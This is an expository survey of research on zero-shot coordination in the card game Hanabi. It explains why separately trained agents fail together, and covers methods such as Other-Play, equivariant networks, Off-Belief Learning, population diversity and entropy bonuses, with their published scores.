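With three or more players, PPO without search did better than older agents that used search. Agents therefore do not need an explicit belief, a view of their partner's intended action or a search during play to score above 24. Forkel and colleagues did not test which parts of their setup made the difference. Training was still slow. A two-player run took more than 40 hours on a modern graphics processor, and a five-player run took more than 100 hours.

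Forkel and colleagues also tested how the entropy coefficient affected play between separately trained agents (cross-play). Higher values slightly lowered most self-play scores but greatly improved cross-play scores.

### The highest scores and the ceiling

As of late 2026, the highest published averages for three or more players still appear to come from hat codes. Grooten and colleagues list these averages, which were obtained by adding SPARTA to WTFWThat, the program that uses hints to send numbers.

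| Players | Team | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Large learned network | 24.42 | 24.66 |
| 3 | WTFWThat | 24.20 | 24.83 |
| 4 | WTFWThat | 24.83 | 24.96 |
| 5 | WTFWThat | 24.89 | 24.94 |

Learned agents score close to the hat code with three players, but about 0.85 points below it with five, where each coded hint informs more partners.

No team can average exactly 25, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, notes that this holds even if the players can see every card and know the order of the deck. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, likewise note that no policy can guarantee an expected score of 25.

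For example, suppose the last three cards in a two-player deck are the three red 1s. The team cannot start the red stack until someone draws one. After that, two more plays or discards empty the deck, and each player then has one final turn. The players can therefore play at most four more cards, but the red stack needs five, so the best possible score is 24.

This problem affects only about one shuffle in 3,900, counting all five colours. Other shuffles fail because too many high cards arrive early. The players' hands fill with cards they will need later, so they have to discard some before the low cards appear.

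Lerer and colleagues point out that nobody knows the highest possible average, but existing scores limit how common shuffles that make a perfect score impossible can be. A game with such a shuffle loses at least a point, so an average of 24.96 means that at most about 4% of four-player shuffles are impossible. In the two-player game, the retraining method got a perfect score 75.9% of the time, so at most about 24% of shuffles are impossible, but many of its other games may have been winnable.

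Another rough comparison is with open-handed play, in which players can see their own cards. The best known score there is Foerster and colleagues' 24.9, about a quarter of a point above the two-player record. Hiding the cards accounts for some of that difference, though 24.9 is not a proven maximum.

These scores show that players who train together, or agree on a program in advance, can find an efficient code, but not that anyone else can understand it. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* notes that most progress on Hanabi has been in self-play, and that the resulting agents often rely on specialised conventions. Search does not remove this dependence. If Ben's conventions differ from those in Ana's blueprint, she may rule out her real hand and then calculate her best move from hands she does not hold.

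## Why do agents that play well with their own copies fail with others?

Separate runs of the same program often settle on different conventions, because self-play rewards agents only for understanding the partners they train with. When researchers team up agents from separate runs, the score can fall from more than 20 points to almost zero.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a developer trains two pairs of agents separately, one with joint policy π₁ and the other with π₂. There are two ways to form a mixed team, depending on which pair supplies the first player. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for the two-player cross-play score, which averages both:

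XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ].

J is the expected score. The lower number shows which pair an agent comes from, and the upper number shows its seat.

With more training runs, researchers fill in a table with one row and one column for each run. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, and the other cells contain the cross-play scores. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. If the gap is small, the agents play about as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners.

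In 2019, Bard and colleagues published two tables showing how agents scored with their own copies and with each other, one for two-player games and one for four-player games. They tested ten separately trained ACHA agents and the best Rainbow agent, with 1,000 games for each combination. In two-player games, the agents scored 20 or more with their own copies. Scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. In four-player games, one agent joined three copies of another, and scores also fell sharply. Because the other three players were copies of the same agent, misunderstandings among them could not explain the drop.

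The tables do not include hand-written programs. Bard and colleagues tried pairing ACHA agents with SmartBot, but SmartBot crashed every time because it was written on the assumption that nobody would make some of the moves ACHA made. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the pairs then scored zero.

Stronger agents can have the same problem. Forkel and colleagues measured both scores for the independent PPO agents that did so well in self-play:

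| Players | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 9.06 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 21.19 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.28 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.77 |

In these tests, each agent on a team came from a different training run, so larger teams had more agents that had not trained together and could misread one another. Training with a higher entropy coefficient closes most of the gap.

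### Equally good conventions that clash

The earlier game with actions A, B and C shows how such gaps can arise. Two players earn 2 if both pick A or both pick B, −2 if one picks A and the other picks B, and 1 if either picks C. If one pair of agents always picks A and another always picks B, each pair scores 2 in self-play, but their cross-play score is ½(−2 − 2) = −2, a gap of 4 points.

Swapping the names A and B leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry of the game. It also turns one pair's policy into the other's. The rules favour neither policy, so chance events in training, such as the network's random starting weights, determine which one a pair learns. Researchers call this symmetry breaking. This is harmless within a pair, but separately trained pairs may break the symmetry in opposite ways. Agents that pick C avoid the problem because the swap does not affect C.

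In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable because each has the same ten cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of naming blue to make a partner play their leftmost card. Naming red would work just as well if both players had learned that convention.

There are 5! = 120 ways to relabel five colours, so a convention that gives each colour a different meaning has 120 equally good versions. If two training runs pick versions at random, they have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing on all five colours. On average they agree on one, and in 44 of the 120 cases they agree on none. Ranks are not interchangeable, because the team has to play 1s before 5s and the deck contains more 1s than 5s.

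Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that two agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder gave the same hint different meanings. One named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

A game without equally good conventions does not have this problem. Tiny Hanabi, a toy coordination game, originally had a single best policy, so Hayler and colleagues had to make its payoffs symmetric before they could use it to test how agents that have not trained together coordinate.

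### Agreeing on a method but not on a policy

Hu and colleagues proposed a problem they called zero-shot coordination. Several developers build agents separately, without knowing which games the agents will play. They may agree on a learning rule but not on the policies it produces. Each developer trains a whole team and keeps one agent, which then plays with the other developers' agents for the first time. The developers also have no shared names for actions or observations, so they cannot agree, for example, that red comes first. Hu and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars from different manufacturers meeting in unfamiliar traffic.

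Ad hoc teamplay is a broader problem than zero-shot coordination because partners may have been built in any way. In zero-shot coordination, the partners' developers were also trying to make them work with strangers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to show why this matters.

In a simple game, two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Agents trained with their own copies learn to choose one particular 1-point lever. Agents from separate training runs rarely choose the same one, so when paired they average about 0.11 points. An agent trained to do well with a population of such partners would also choose among the nine. But if all the developers want their agents to coordinate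 with strangers, each agent should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose score differs from all the others.

Hu and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents score only if they choose the same lever. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and a tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to maximise their own team's score, so they never settle on the 0.9 lever. In 30 runs, they earned 1 point with their training partners but failed with other agents, which could have settled on a different 1-point lever. Agents trained with the researchers' new learning rule, other-play, chose the 0.9 lever because it was the only one they could tell apart from the rest, and they earned 0.9 with both training partners and other agents trained the same way.

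### Training with relabelled partners

The new rule, Other-Play, trains each agent to do well with a partner who may have broken the symmetries differently. For two players, it looks for the joint policy π that maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Here φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, and φ(π²) is the second player's policy relabelled by φ. The symmetries include the identity, which changes nothing.

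The game with actions A, B and C has two symmetries: keeping the names as they are and swapping A with B. If both agents always pick A, the relabelled partner picks A half the time and B half the time, so the Other-Play value is ½(2) + ½(−2) = 0. Always picking B has the same value. Always picking C scores 1 under either symmetry, so Other-Play selects it even though it scores lower in self-play.

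Agents can also choose their actions at random. Suppose each picks C with probability *c*. After relabelling, the pair averages 0 if neither agent picks C and scores 1 otherwise. Their expected score is 1 − (1 − *c*)², which is highest when *c* is 1.

In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the colours separately for each player at the start of every game. Ana's red might be Ben's blue, so if she names red, he receives a hint about blue. His cards and stacks also appear in his own colours, so he still learns which cards match and which stack they belong to. But the players can no longer use red to mean "play your newest card", because the colour Ben sees has no fixed relation to the one Ana named. Developers can add this shuffling to any self-play method.

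#### Results with other agents

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder for two players. They also tested both versions with the extra task of learning to predict whether an agent's own cards are playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents with each method, three runs for each of four network designs. Every pairing played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
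|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play and barely lowered self-play scores. But the prediction task alone, which does not shuffle colours, improved cross-play even more, so breaking the colour symmetry was only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to rely on literal information and confident predictions.

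The design of the network also affected cross-play scores. With Other-Play, agents with the simplest networks played together almost perfectly. Agents with larger networks learned a wider range of strategies and scored lower in cross-play.

#### Results with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent got easier deals.

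Under lenient scoring, people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. This result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the test involved only one agent of each kind and people from a single club.

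The self-play agent played fairly well with agents that differed only in their random seed, averaging 20.99 points in cross-play, but it did poorly with people. Agents from similar training runs may share habits that people do not have, so a high cross-play score does not guarantee good play with a human partner.

### What Other-Play leaves unsolved

#### Someone has to supply the symmetries

Hu and colleagues gave the program Hanabi's colour symmetries, which are obvious from the rules. Symmetries may be much harder to find in an unfamiliar problem. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them is equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from the names of their points.

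*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for known symmetries by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the agents at the same time.

#### Several solutions can be equally good

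Hu and colleagues argued that if every developer used Other-Play, none could do better by switching to another learning rule. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof assumed a single best solution. They gave a counterexample, a two-round game with two levers. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 otherwise. They see each other's first choice before making the second.

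The levers are interchangeable, so the players can only choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both the repeating plan and the switching plan have an expected total of 0 + ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5 points, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their expected total is −0.5.

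Treutlein and colleagues fixed the method by adding a tie-breaking function. Each developer trains several policies, scores them all with the same function and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, this function was a neural network with fixed random weights that turned records of games into numbers. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this approach is optimal when developers share an algorithm but not labels. In tests with up to 32 policies to choose from, it came close to the best possible score.

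Treutlein and colleagues were still dissatisfied with their own solution, because developers who agree on an arbitrary tie-breaking function have made the kind of prior arrangement that zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. They therefore proposed a stricter version of the problem, in which developers may share high-level ideas ("repeat whatever worked" might be one) but not random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. For Other-Play, such details may matter little in practice, since Wolski and colleagues varied them in another cooperative game, Yokai, and found no meaningful effect on cross-play.

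Sometimes a game gives agents no basis for agreeing on a choice. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that removing arbitrary conventions does not help agents choose among options that remain symmetric during a game. The paper's solution is to give the agents an extra signal based on shared attention.

#### Private conventions do not need particular colours

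Shuffling the colours only disrupts conventions that treat colours differently. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is the same under all 120 relabellings, so the shuffling did not discourage it. The most compatible Other-Play agent often used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card. If the two played together, the first agent could mistake a hint to keep a card for an instruction to play its fifth card, and misplay.

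Rank hints can also carry private meanings that an agent trained separately would have no reason to expect. With one of Bard and colleagues' ACHA agents, a hint about 1s led the partner to play its newest card 64% of the time, while a hint about 4s led it to play its second-newest card 55% of the time.

Agents trained with Other-Play could still learn a hat code. In the recommendation strategy described earlier, it makes no difference which colour a hint names, so shuffling the colours would not disrupt the code. But two teams could assign the numbers to hints in different ways and be unable to understand each other.

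### Building colour symmetry into the network

Other-Play encourages an agent to treat the colours alike, but does not guarantee it. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) designed a network that does guarantee it, by making the agent's policy equivariant. A policy is equivariant if relabelling its observations relabels its actions in the same way and changes nothing else. If Ana's policy is equivariant and she would name red in some position, she would name blue in the same position with red and blue swapped.

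The method turns any network ψ into an equivariant one:

S(ψ)(*x*) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ ψ(L_g *x*), summed over every relabelling *g* in a set G.

L_g recolours the observation *x*, and K_g⁻¹ converts the network's output back to the original colours. The program runs the network on the same position in several colourings and averages the converted outputs. If the position starts in different colours, the network receives the same set of versions in another order, so the average changes only in its colour names. This works only if combining any two colour relabellings in G gives another one in G.

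Averaging over all 120 relabellings would take a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of five and ten. They trained ten agents with each set and then applied the averaging. In cross-play, the agents with ten relabellings averaged 16.08 points and lost all their lives in 19.7% of games. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents without the prediction task averaged 15.32 points and lost all their lives in 30.8% of games.

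The averaging can also improve agents that are already trained. The table shows the effect of ten relabellings, with 5,000 games for each pairing. The percentages are the share of games lost on the third misplay, which score 0.

| Agents | Cross-play before | Cross-play after | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
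| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |

Averaging a policy over colour relabellings leaves it unchanged if it is already fully equivariant. Averaging improved the Other-Play agents, so their training cannot have removed all colour-specific behaviour. But the improvement was only 1.16 points, compared with an earlier gap of 8.61 points between self-play and cross-play. Treutlein and colleagues had suggested that the gap might come from incompatible optimal policies instead of imperfect training. The small improvement is consistent with that explanation, but the averaging covered only 10 of the 120 relabellings, so some colour-specific play may have remained.

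Lost games, which score zero, account for most of the gap. The Other-Play teams averaged 15.32 points overall and kept at least one life in 69.2% of their games. Those games must have averaged about 22.1 points (15.32/0.692), less than two points below the agents' self-play average.

An equivariant agent is not necessarily a good partner, since a random policy is also equivariant. In the game with A, B and C, averaging an agent that always picks A gives one that picks A or B at random. Two such agents score 0 on average, while two agents that both pick C score 1. Muglich and colleagues warn that averaging can make an agent close to random if it behaves very differently in each colouring. This may be why the Simplified Action Decoder agents gained so little.

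### Learning which conventions are interchangeable

*Expected Return Symmetries* addresses both the need for known symmetries and the conventions that colour shuffling misses by using a looser definition of symmetry. A relabelling of observations and actions counts as a symmetry if it turns every optimal policy into another that scores equally well, even if it changes the rules of the game. The definition includes only policies that sometimes try other actions, so that it also covers unusual positions.

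In a simple example, two agents must choose the same action, 0 or 1. Matching on 0 earns a point immediately, while matching on 1 earns the same total by a different route. Swapping the actions changes how the game unfolds, so the swap is not a symmetry under the strict definition. But an agent that prefers 0 will fail to match an equally successful one that prefers 1, and the looser definition of symmetry includes this swap.

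In two-player Hanabi, each developer's program learns such relabellings from its own agents:

1. It trains six policies with ordinary self-play.
2. It picks a pair of actions to swap and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the existing policies still score well. The policies themselves do not change. The program repeats this for 64 randomly chosen swaps.
3. It keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the scores.
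4. It trains five new policies using Other-Play with these relabellings, and enters the one with the highest score in cross-play.

The learning objective also favours relabellings that can be combined and reversed, as true symmetries can. The table compares groups of five agents trained with independent PPO.

| Relabellings in training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
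| None | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| All 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned relabellings cut the gap from about 20 points to about 2, while lowering self-play scores by 0.3 points. The program was given no information about which colours were interchangeable, yet it did far better than Other-Play, which had the complete list. This is strong evidence that most of these agents' private conventions did not depend on colour alone.

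Forkel and colleagues note that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the program may miss some of the true ones. The results also depend heavily on the policies it learns from. Each relabelling must match actions and observations one to one, so it cannot turn "repeat" into "switch" in the two-lever game, and agents can still learn incompatible plans there.

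## Can training stop agents from inventing private codes?

Training can leave agents with conventions, as long as it makes separate runs settle on the same ones. Off-Belief Learning, introduced in 2021, does this by controlling how agents interpret one another's past actions. In 2025, a standard learning method with a larger bonus for varied actions did slightly better in two-player Hanabi.

### When strangers should pay for certainty

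Forkel and colleagues study the cat-and-dog game from earlier with slightly different payoffs. Alice now loses 3 points if she shows Bob the animal, and she can also end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can earn 1 point by ending the game instead of guessing. As before, using the light carries no penalty, and a correct guess earns 10 points while a wrong one loses 10.

A pair that has agreed on what the light means can score 10 every time. But "on" could mean "cat" or "dog", and nothing in the game favours either code.

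| Plan | Score with a training partner | Average score if half of all pairs use each code |
|---|---|---|
| Use the light as a code | 10 | 0 |
| Reveal the animal | 7 | 7 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 | 1 |

If Bob does not know which code Alice uses, guessing earns ½(10) + ½(−10) = 0 on average, so he should bail out instead. Revealing the animal earns 10 − 3 = 7 regardless of which code either player prefers. Agents that cannot agree on a code beforehand should therefore reveal the animal, although this earns 3 points less than using a shared code. Training with Other-Play also leads agents to reveal the animal, but only if the programmer specifies that cats and dogs are interchangeable.

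### Off-Belief Learning

In self-play, an agent's current policy affects both how it interprets past actions and what it expects to happen next. Hu, Lerer and colleagues separate these two effects in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). While learning a new policy π₁, the agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had taken them, but it assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

The value of action *a* after history *h* is

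Q(*a* | *h*) = Σ P(*s* | *h*, π₀) · R(*s*, *a*, π₁), summed over the hidden states *s*.

The first factor is the probability of *s* if π₀ had produced all the earlier actions. The second is the expected remaining score if the player takes *a* in that state and everyone then follows π₁. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

π₁(*a* | *h*) ∝ exp(Q(*a* | *h*) / T).

The temperature T is a small positive number. As it approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

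At level 1, π₀ picks legal actions at random. In the cat-and-dog game, this leads to the following reasoning:

1. Bob sees that the light is on. A random Alice would turn it on equally often for a cat and a dog, so the light tells him nothing and he bails out for 1 point.
2. If Alice reveals the animal, Bob can see it and names it for 10 points.
3. Alice expects Bob to behave this way. Using the light or ending the game is worth 1 point, and revealing is worth 7, so she reveals.

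Hu and colleagues tested a version in which agents lose 5 points for revealing. Level 1 agents from separate runs all learned to reveal, and they scored 5 when paired with each other. Self-play agents learned one of two light codes and scored either 10 or −10 when paired with agents from other runs.

#### Why separate runs should agree

Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ and temperature lead to exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the last turn. On that turn, the player's beliefs depend only on π₀, so the value of each action is fixed, and the temperature converts these values into fixed probabilities. Equally good actions get the same probability, so ties are not broken at random. Once the last turn is settled, the same calculation settles the turn before it, and so on. This method doesn't work for self-play because a player's beliefs on the last turn depend on earlier choices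 that are still changing.

The proof for Off-Belief Learning requires players to take turns. If two players must choose the same lever at the same moment, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play. Developers can make such a game turn-based by hiding the first player's choice from the second, but which player they put first may change the resulting policy.

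#### Building conventions one level at a time

A level 1 agent still chooses its hints carefully. If Ana tells Ben that his newest card is red, he learns only its colour, but she may have chosen that hint because the colour was all he needed to play the card.

Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀. A level 1 partner would give Ben facts that help him, so he now infers that the red card is probably useful. If his partner passes up an action that looks good, he infers that she can see a reason to avoid it. Level 3 interprets actions as if level 2 had taken them, and so on. This is why the convention gap reported earlier rises with each level.

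In Hanabi, the program cannot calculate the beliefs exactly, so it trains each level in two stages. It first trains a neural network on games played by π₀ to predict a player's hidden hand. Then, as the new agent learns, the program repeatedly replaces the agent's real hand with one drawn from this network. It tries the agent's chosen action in this imagined game, simulates the partner's reply and uses the result to update the action's value, while the real game continues separately.

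The replacement is essential because, as Hu and colleagues point out, just giving a self-play agent the literal probabilities as an input would not stop it from forming conventions. The agent would still learn from what happened in real games, where its partner's choices depend on the hidden cards.

The table shows two-player averages over five training runs. Rank Bot and Colour Bot are learned agents that tend to communicate with rank hints and colour hints respectively.

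| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-Belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-Belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-Belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 agents play well with almost no conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. In another 28% of plays they knew only the rank, but the researchers inspected these cases and found that the cards were safe to play whatever their colour. The three higher levels add about 3.2 points in self-play, which is a rough measure of how much these agents gain from interpretation.

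Other-Play does well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents. The Off-Belief agents are more flexible, but they also develop a preference for colour hints. From level 2 to level 4, their score with Colour Bot rises by about 3 points while their score with Rank Bot falls by 1.5. Separate runs agree on what colour hints mean, but a partner with other habits may read them differently.

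With three players, level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play.

#### What the method ignores

An Off-Belief agent cannot adopt a convention that arises during a game. Suppose Ana names a rank three times, and each time Ben's newest card turns out to be playable. If Ben were human, he might start to expect the pattern to continue. An Off-Belief agent in his place would keep interpreting Ana's hints as if an agent one level below had given them, however clearly her behaviour showed otherwise. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think that adapting within a game will require fundamentally new methods. They add that the method also doesn't capture how people discard predictably in case a partner has misunderstood something.

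The uniqueness theorem also assumes exact calculation. In the cat-and-dog game, higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations rarely arose in training and small errors grew from level to level.

### Responding to the level below

Off-Belief Learning resembles k-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory. A level 1 player finds the best response to a random partner, a level 2 player finds the best response to a level 1 player, and so on. In k-level reasoning, the agent assumes that its partner has played at the lower level so far and will continue to do so.

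Assuming that a partner acts at random can make useful cooperation look pointless. In Forkel and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, a level 1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random between "cat", "dog" and bailing out, even if she reveals the animal to him. Revealing it is then worth (10 − 10 + 1)/3 − 3, or about −2.7 points, so she ends the game for 1 point instead. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with a closely related method ended the game at level 1 and moved straight to incompatible light codes at higher levels.

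K-level reasoning nevertheless works fairly well in Hanabi if all the levels train together. Cui and colleagues compared two training schedules for five levels in the two-player game. In the sequential schedule, each level trained for 24 hours with a finished copy of the level below. In the synchronous schedule, all five levels trained at once for 24 hours, and each regularly received an updated copy of its partner. A third version also trained an extra agent to play well with every level, with most weight on the top two.

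| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 14.80 |
| Synchronous | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 |
| Synchronous with extra agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 |

Each sequential agent had learned the quirks of one partner. A level 5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. With these unfamiliar partners, the share of games it lost on the third misplay rose from 0.4% to 19.8%. For synchronous agents, that share rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

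Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to randomness. Early in training, every agent acts nearly at random, and its actions become more predictable over time. An agent that trains alongside its partner therefore plays with many versions of that partner, some of them quite erratic. It sees more situations as a result, and the partner's choices are less informative, so it relies more on the literal meaning of hints.

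To test the second effect, the researchers trained networks to predict hidden cards from a level 1 partner's behaviour. The error was 1.58 when the networks learned from the finished partner and 1.70 when they learned from a mixture of versions saved during training. The difference is modest, but it supports the idea that varied partners make private signals harder to use. Forkel and colleagues later obtained a much larger effect by adding randomness directly.

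### Keeping the belief network accurate

In Off-Belief Learning, the network that predicts hidden hands is trained on games played by one policy and then used in games played by another. The mismatch is worst at level 1, where the network learns from random games, which end quickly with scores near zero, and the new agent then uses it in long games that score about 20.

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training the network on positions that the new agent reaches. Copying the hidden hands from those games would teach the network to interpret the new agent's choices. The method instead uses the current network to sample a hand that fits the old policy, simulates that policy's next action, and trains on the result.

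To make the problem visible, the researchers gave teams only two lives and stopped the software from rejecting impossible hands. The ordinary network produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns, and level 1 agents averaged 16.71 points in cross-play. With the new training, the network produced a possible hand on more than 99.5% of turns, and the agents averaged 21.15 points.

In the standard game, Cui and colleagues also trained each agent with partners from the levels just above and below it. Ordinary Off-Belief Learning reached 24.10 in cross-play at level 3 but fell to 23.99 by level 5. With both changes, the score kept rising and reached 24.30 at level 5, the best two-player cross-play result until Forkel and colleagues' work. Cui and colleagues describe their procedures as rough approximations that are not guaranteed to reach the exact solution.

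### Training against varied partners

A different approach is to prepare an agent for many conventions instead of steering every training run towards the same ones. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained a population of partners with a bonus for playing differently from one another, and trained another agent to play well with all of them. In Hanabi, this agent did better in cross-play than both self-play agents and agents trained with a population that had no such bonus.

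Later methods encourage variety in other ways. Any-Play adds a reward for diverse behaviour to self-play, and it improved the Simplified Action Decoder's results with agents trained by other algorithms. Adversarial diversity methods train partners to score badly with one another so that they develop incompatible conventions. But an agent can also lower the score by recognising an unfamiliar partner and deliberately playing badly, which teaches its future teammate nothing about conventions.

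Training with a large population of partners takes a lot of memory and computing time. Hui, Yu and colleagues reduce both in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) by giving all the partners one shared network, with a small separate part for each partner's decisions. An extra training term pushes these parts to choose different actions in the same situation, because without it the partners soon became nearly identical.

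They tested agents with partners from other runs of the same method and, separately, with 40 agents from four kinds of self-play training. The table shows two-player results. The last three methods used populations of five, and Hui and colleagues ran all three with their shared network.

| Method | Cross-play within the method | With 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
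| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Trajectory diversity | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| Population with an entropy bonus | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| Hui and colleagues' method | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning was the best method when its agents played with others of their kind, but the worst when they played with a set of 40 test agents. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability. That conclusion is too strong, because the 40 agents had no training for playing with strangers, so the second test measures ad hoc teamplay instead. The results do show that an agent can agree almost perfectly with others of its kind and still be nearly useless with different partners.

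The differences among the three population methods in the second test are too small to rank them, because each average has a standard error of about 3 points. A larger training population did not always help. In five-player games, Hui and colleagues' agents averaged 6.18 points with unfamiliar partners after training with a population of two, 11.35 with a population of five, 11.39 with eight and 9.10 with fifteen.

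### Rewarding agents for staying unpredictable

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can make separate runs agree. Many standard methods already include a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its action probabilities:

H = −Σ π(*a* | *h*) log π(*a* | *h*).

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Developers usually keep the entropy coefficient α small, because random actions lower the score.

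#### The theorem

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and this policy treats interchangeable options alike. Agents from separate runs would then play exactly as well together as with their training partners. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The agent stores a separate number for each action after each possible history, instead of using a neural network.
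- Training follows the exact slope of the expected reward and bonus, in infinitely small steps.
- The bonus on each turn affects only the action probabilities on that turn, and agents get no reward for steering towards later turns with more entropy.

An earlier version of the paper also claimed that ordinary training with finite steps and noisy estimates would almost surely reach the same policy. The researchers later found a mistake in that part of the proof and could not repair it. They still believe the claim but now present it as a conjecture.

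The third assumption excludes a popular method called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, because it rewards future entropy. Suppose players in the earlier A, B and C game get an extra round with ten worthless actions if they both pick A or both pick B. The extra round offers more entropy, so a larger entropy bonus gives them a stronger reason to settle on A or B. Players trained in separate runs can still settle on different letters.

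#### Why it works

When training with the exact slope comes to rest, each agent's probabilities satisfy

π(*a* | *h*) ∝ exp(Q(*a* | *h*) / α),

where Q is the expected remaining score if everyone follows π. This has the same form as the rule in Off-Belief Learning, but here the agent's beliefs come from π itself instead of a fixed π₀. At small α, several policies can satisfy the equation. At large α, only one can.

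The A, B and C game, in which C is the safe choice, shows how the alternatives disappear. If a partner picks A with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, then A is worth 4(*p* − *q*) points more than B. When both players use the same policy, the equation requires

log(*p*/*q*) = 4(*p* − *q*)/α.

Equal probabilities always satisfy this, and unequal ones can too if α is small. A slight preference for A makes A more valuable to the partner, whose own preference for A then grows. Solving the equations for all three actions gives a threshold of about 1.1. Above that, the bonus evens out the probabilities faster than the players can reinforce each other's preference. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, agents still split between A and B at α = 1.0 but not at 1.2.

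The resulting policy is compatible but erratic. At α = 1.2, each player picks C about 44% of the time and A and B about 28% each, for an average of 0.69 points. The last step, which the researchers call greedification, removes the randomness after training by making the agent always take its most probable action. Both players then pick C and score 1. Greedification preserves the symmetry, and by the equation above, the most probable action also has the highest expected value, provided that the partner acts as randomly as it did during training.

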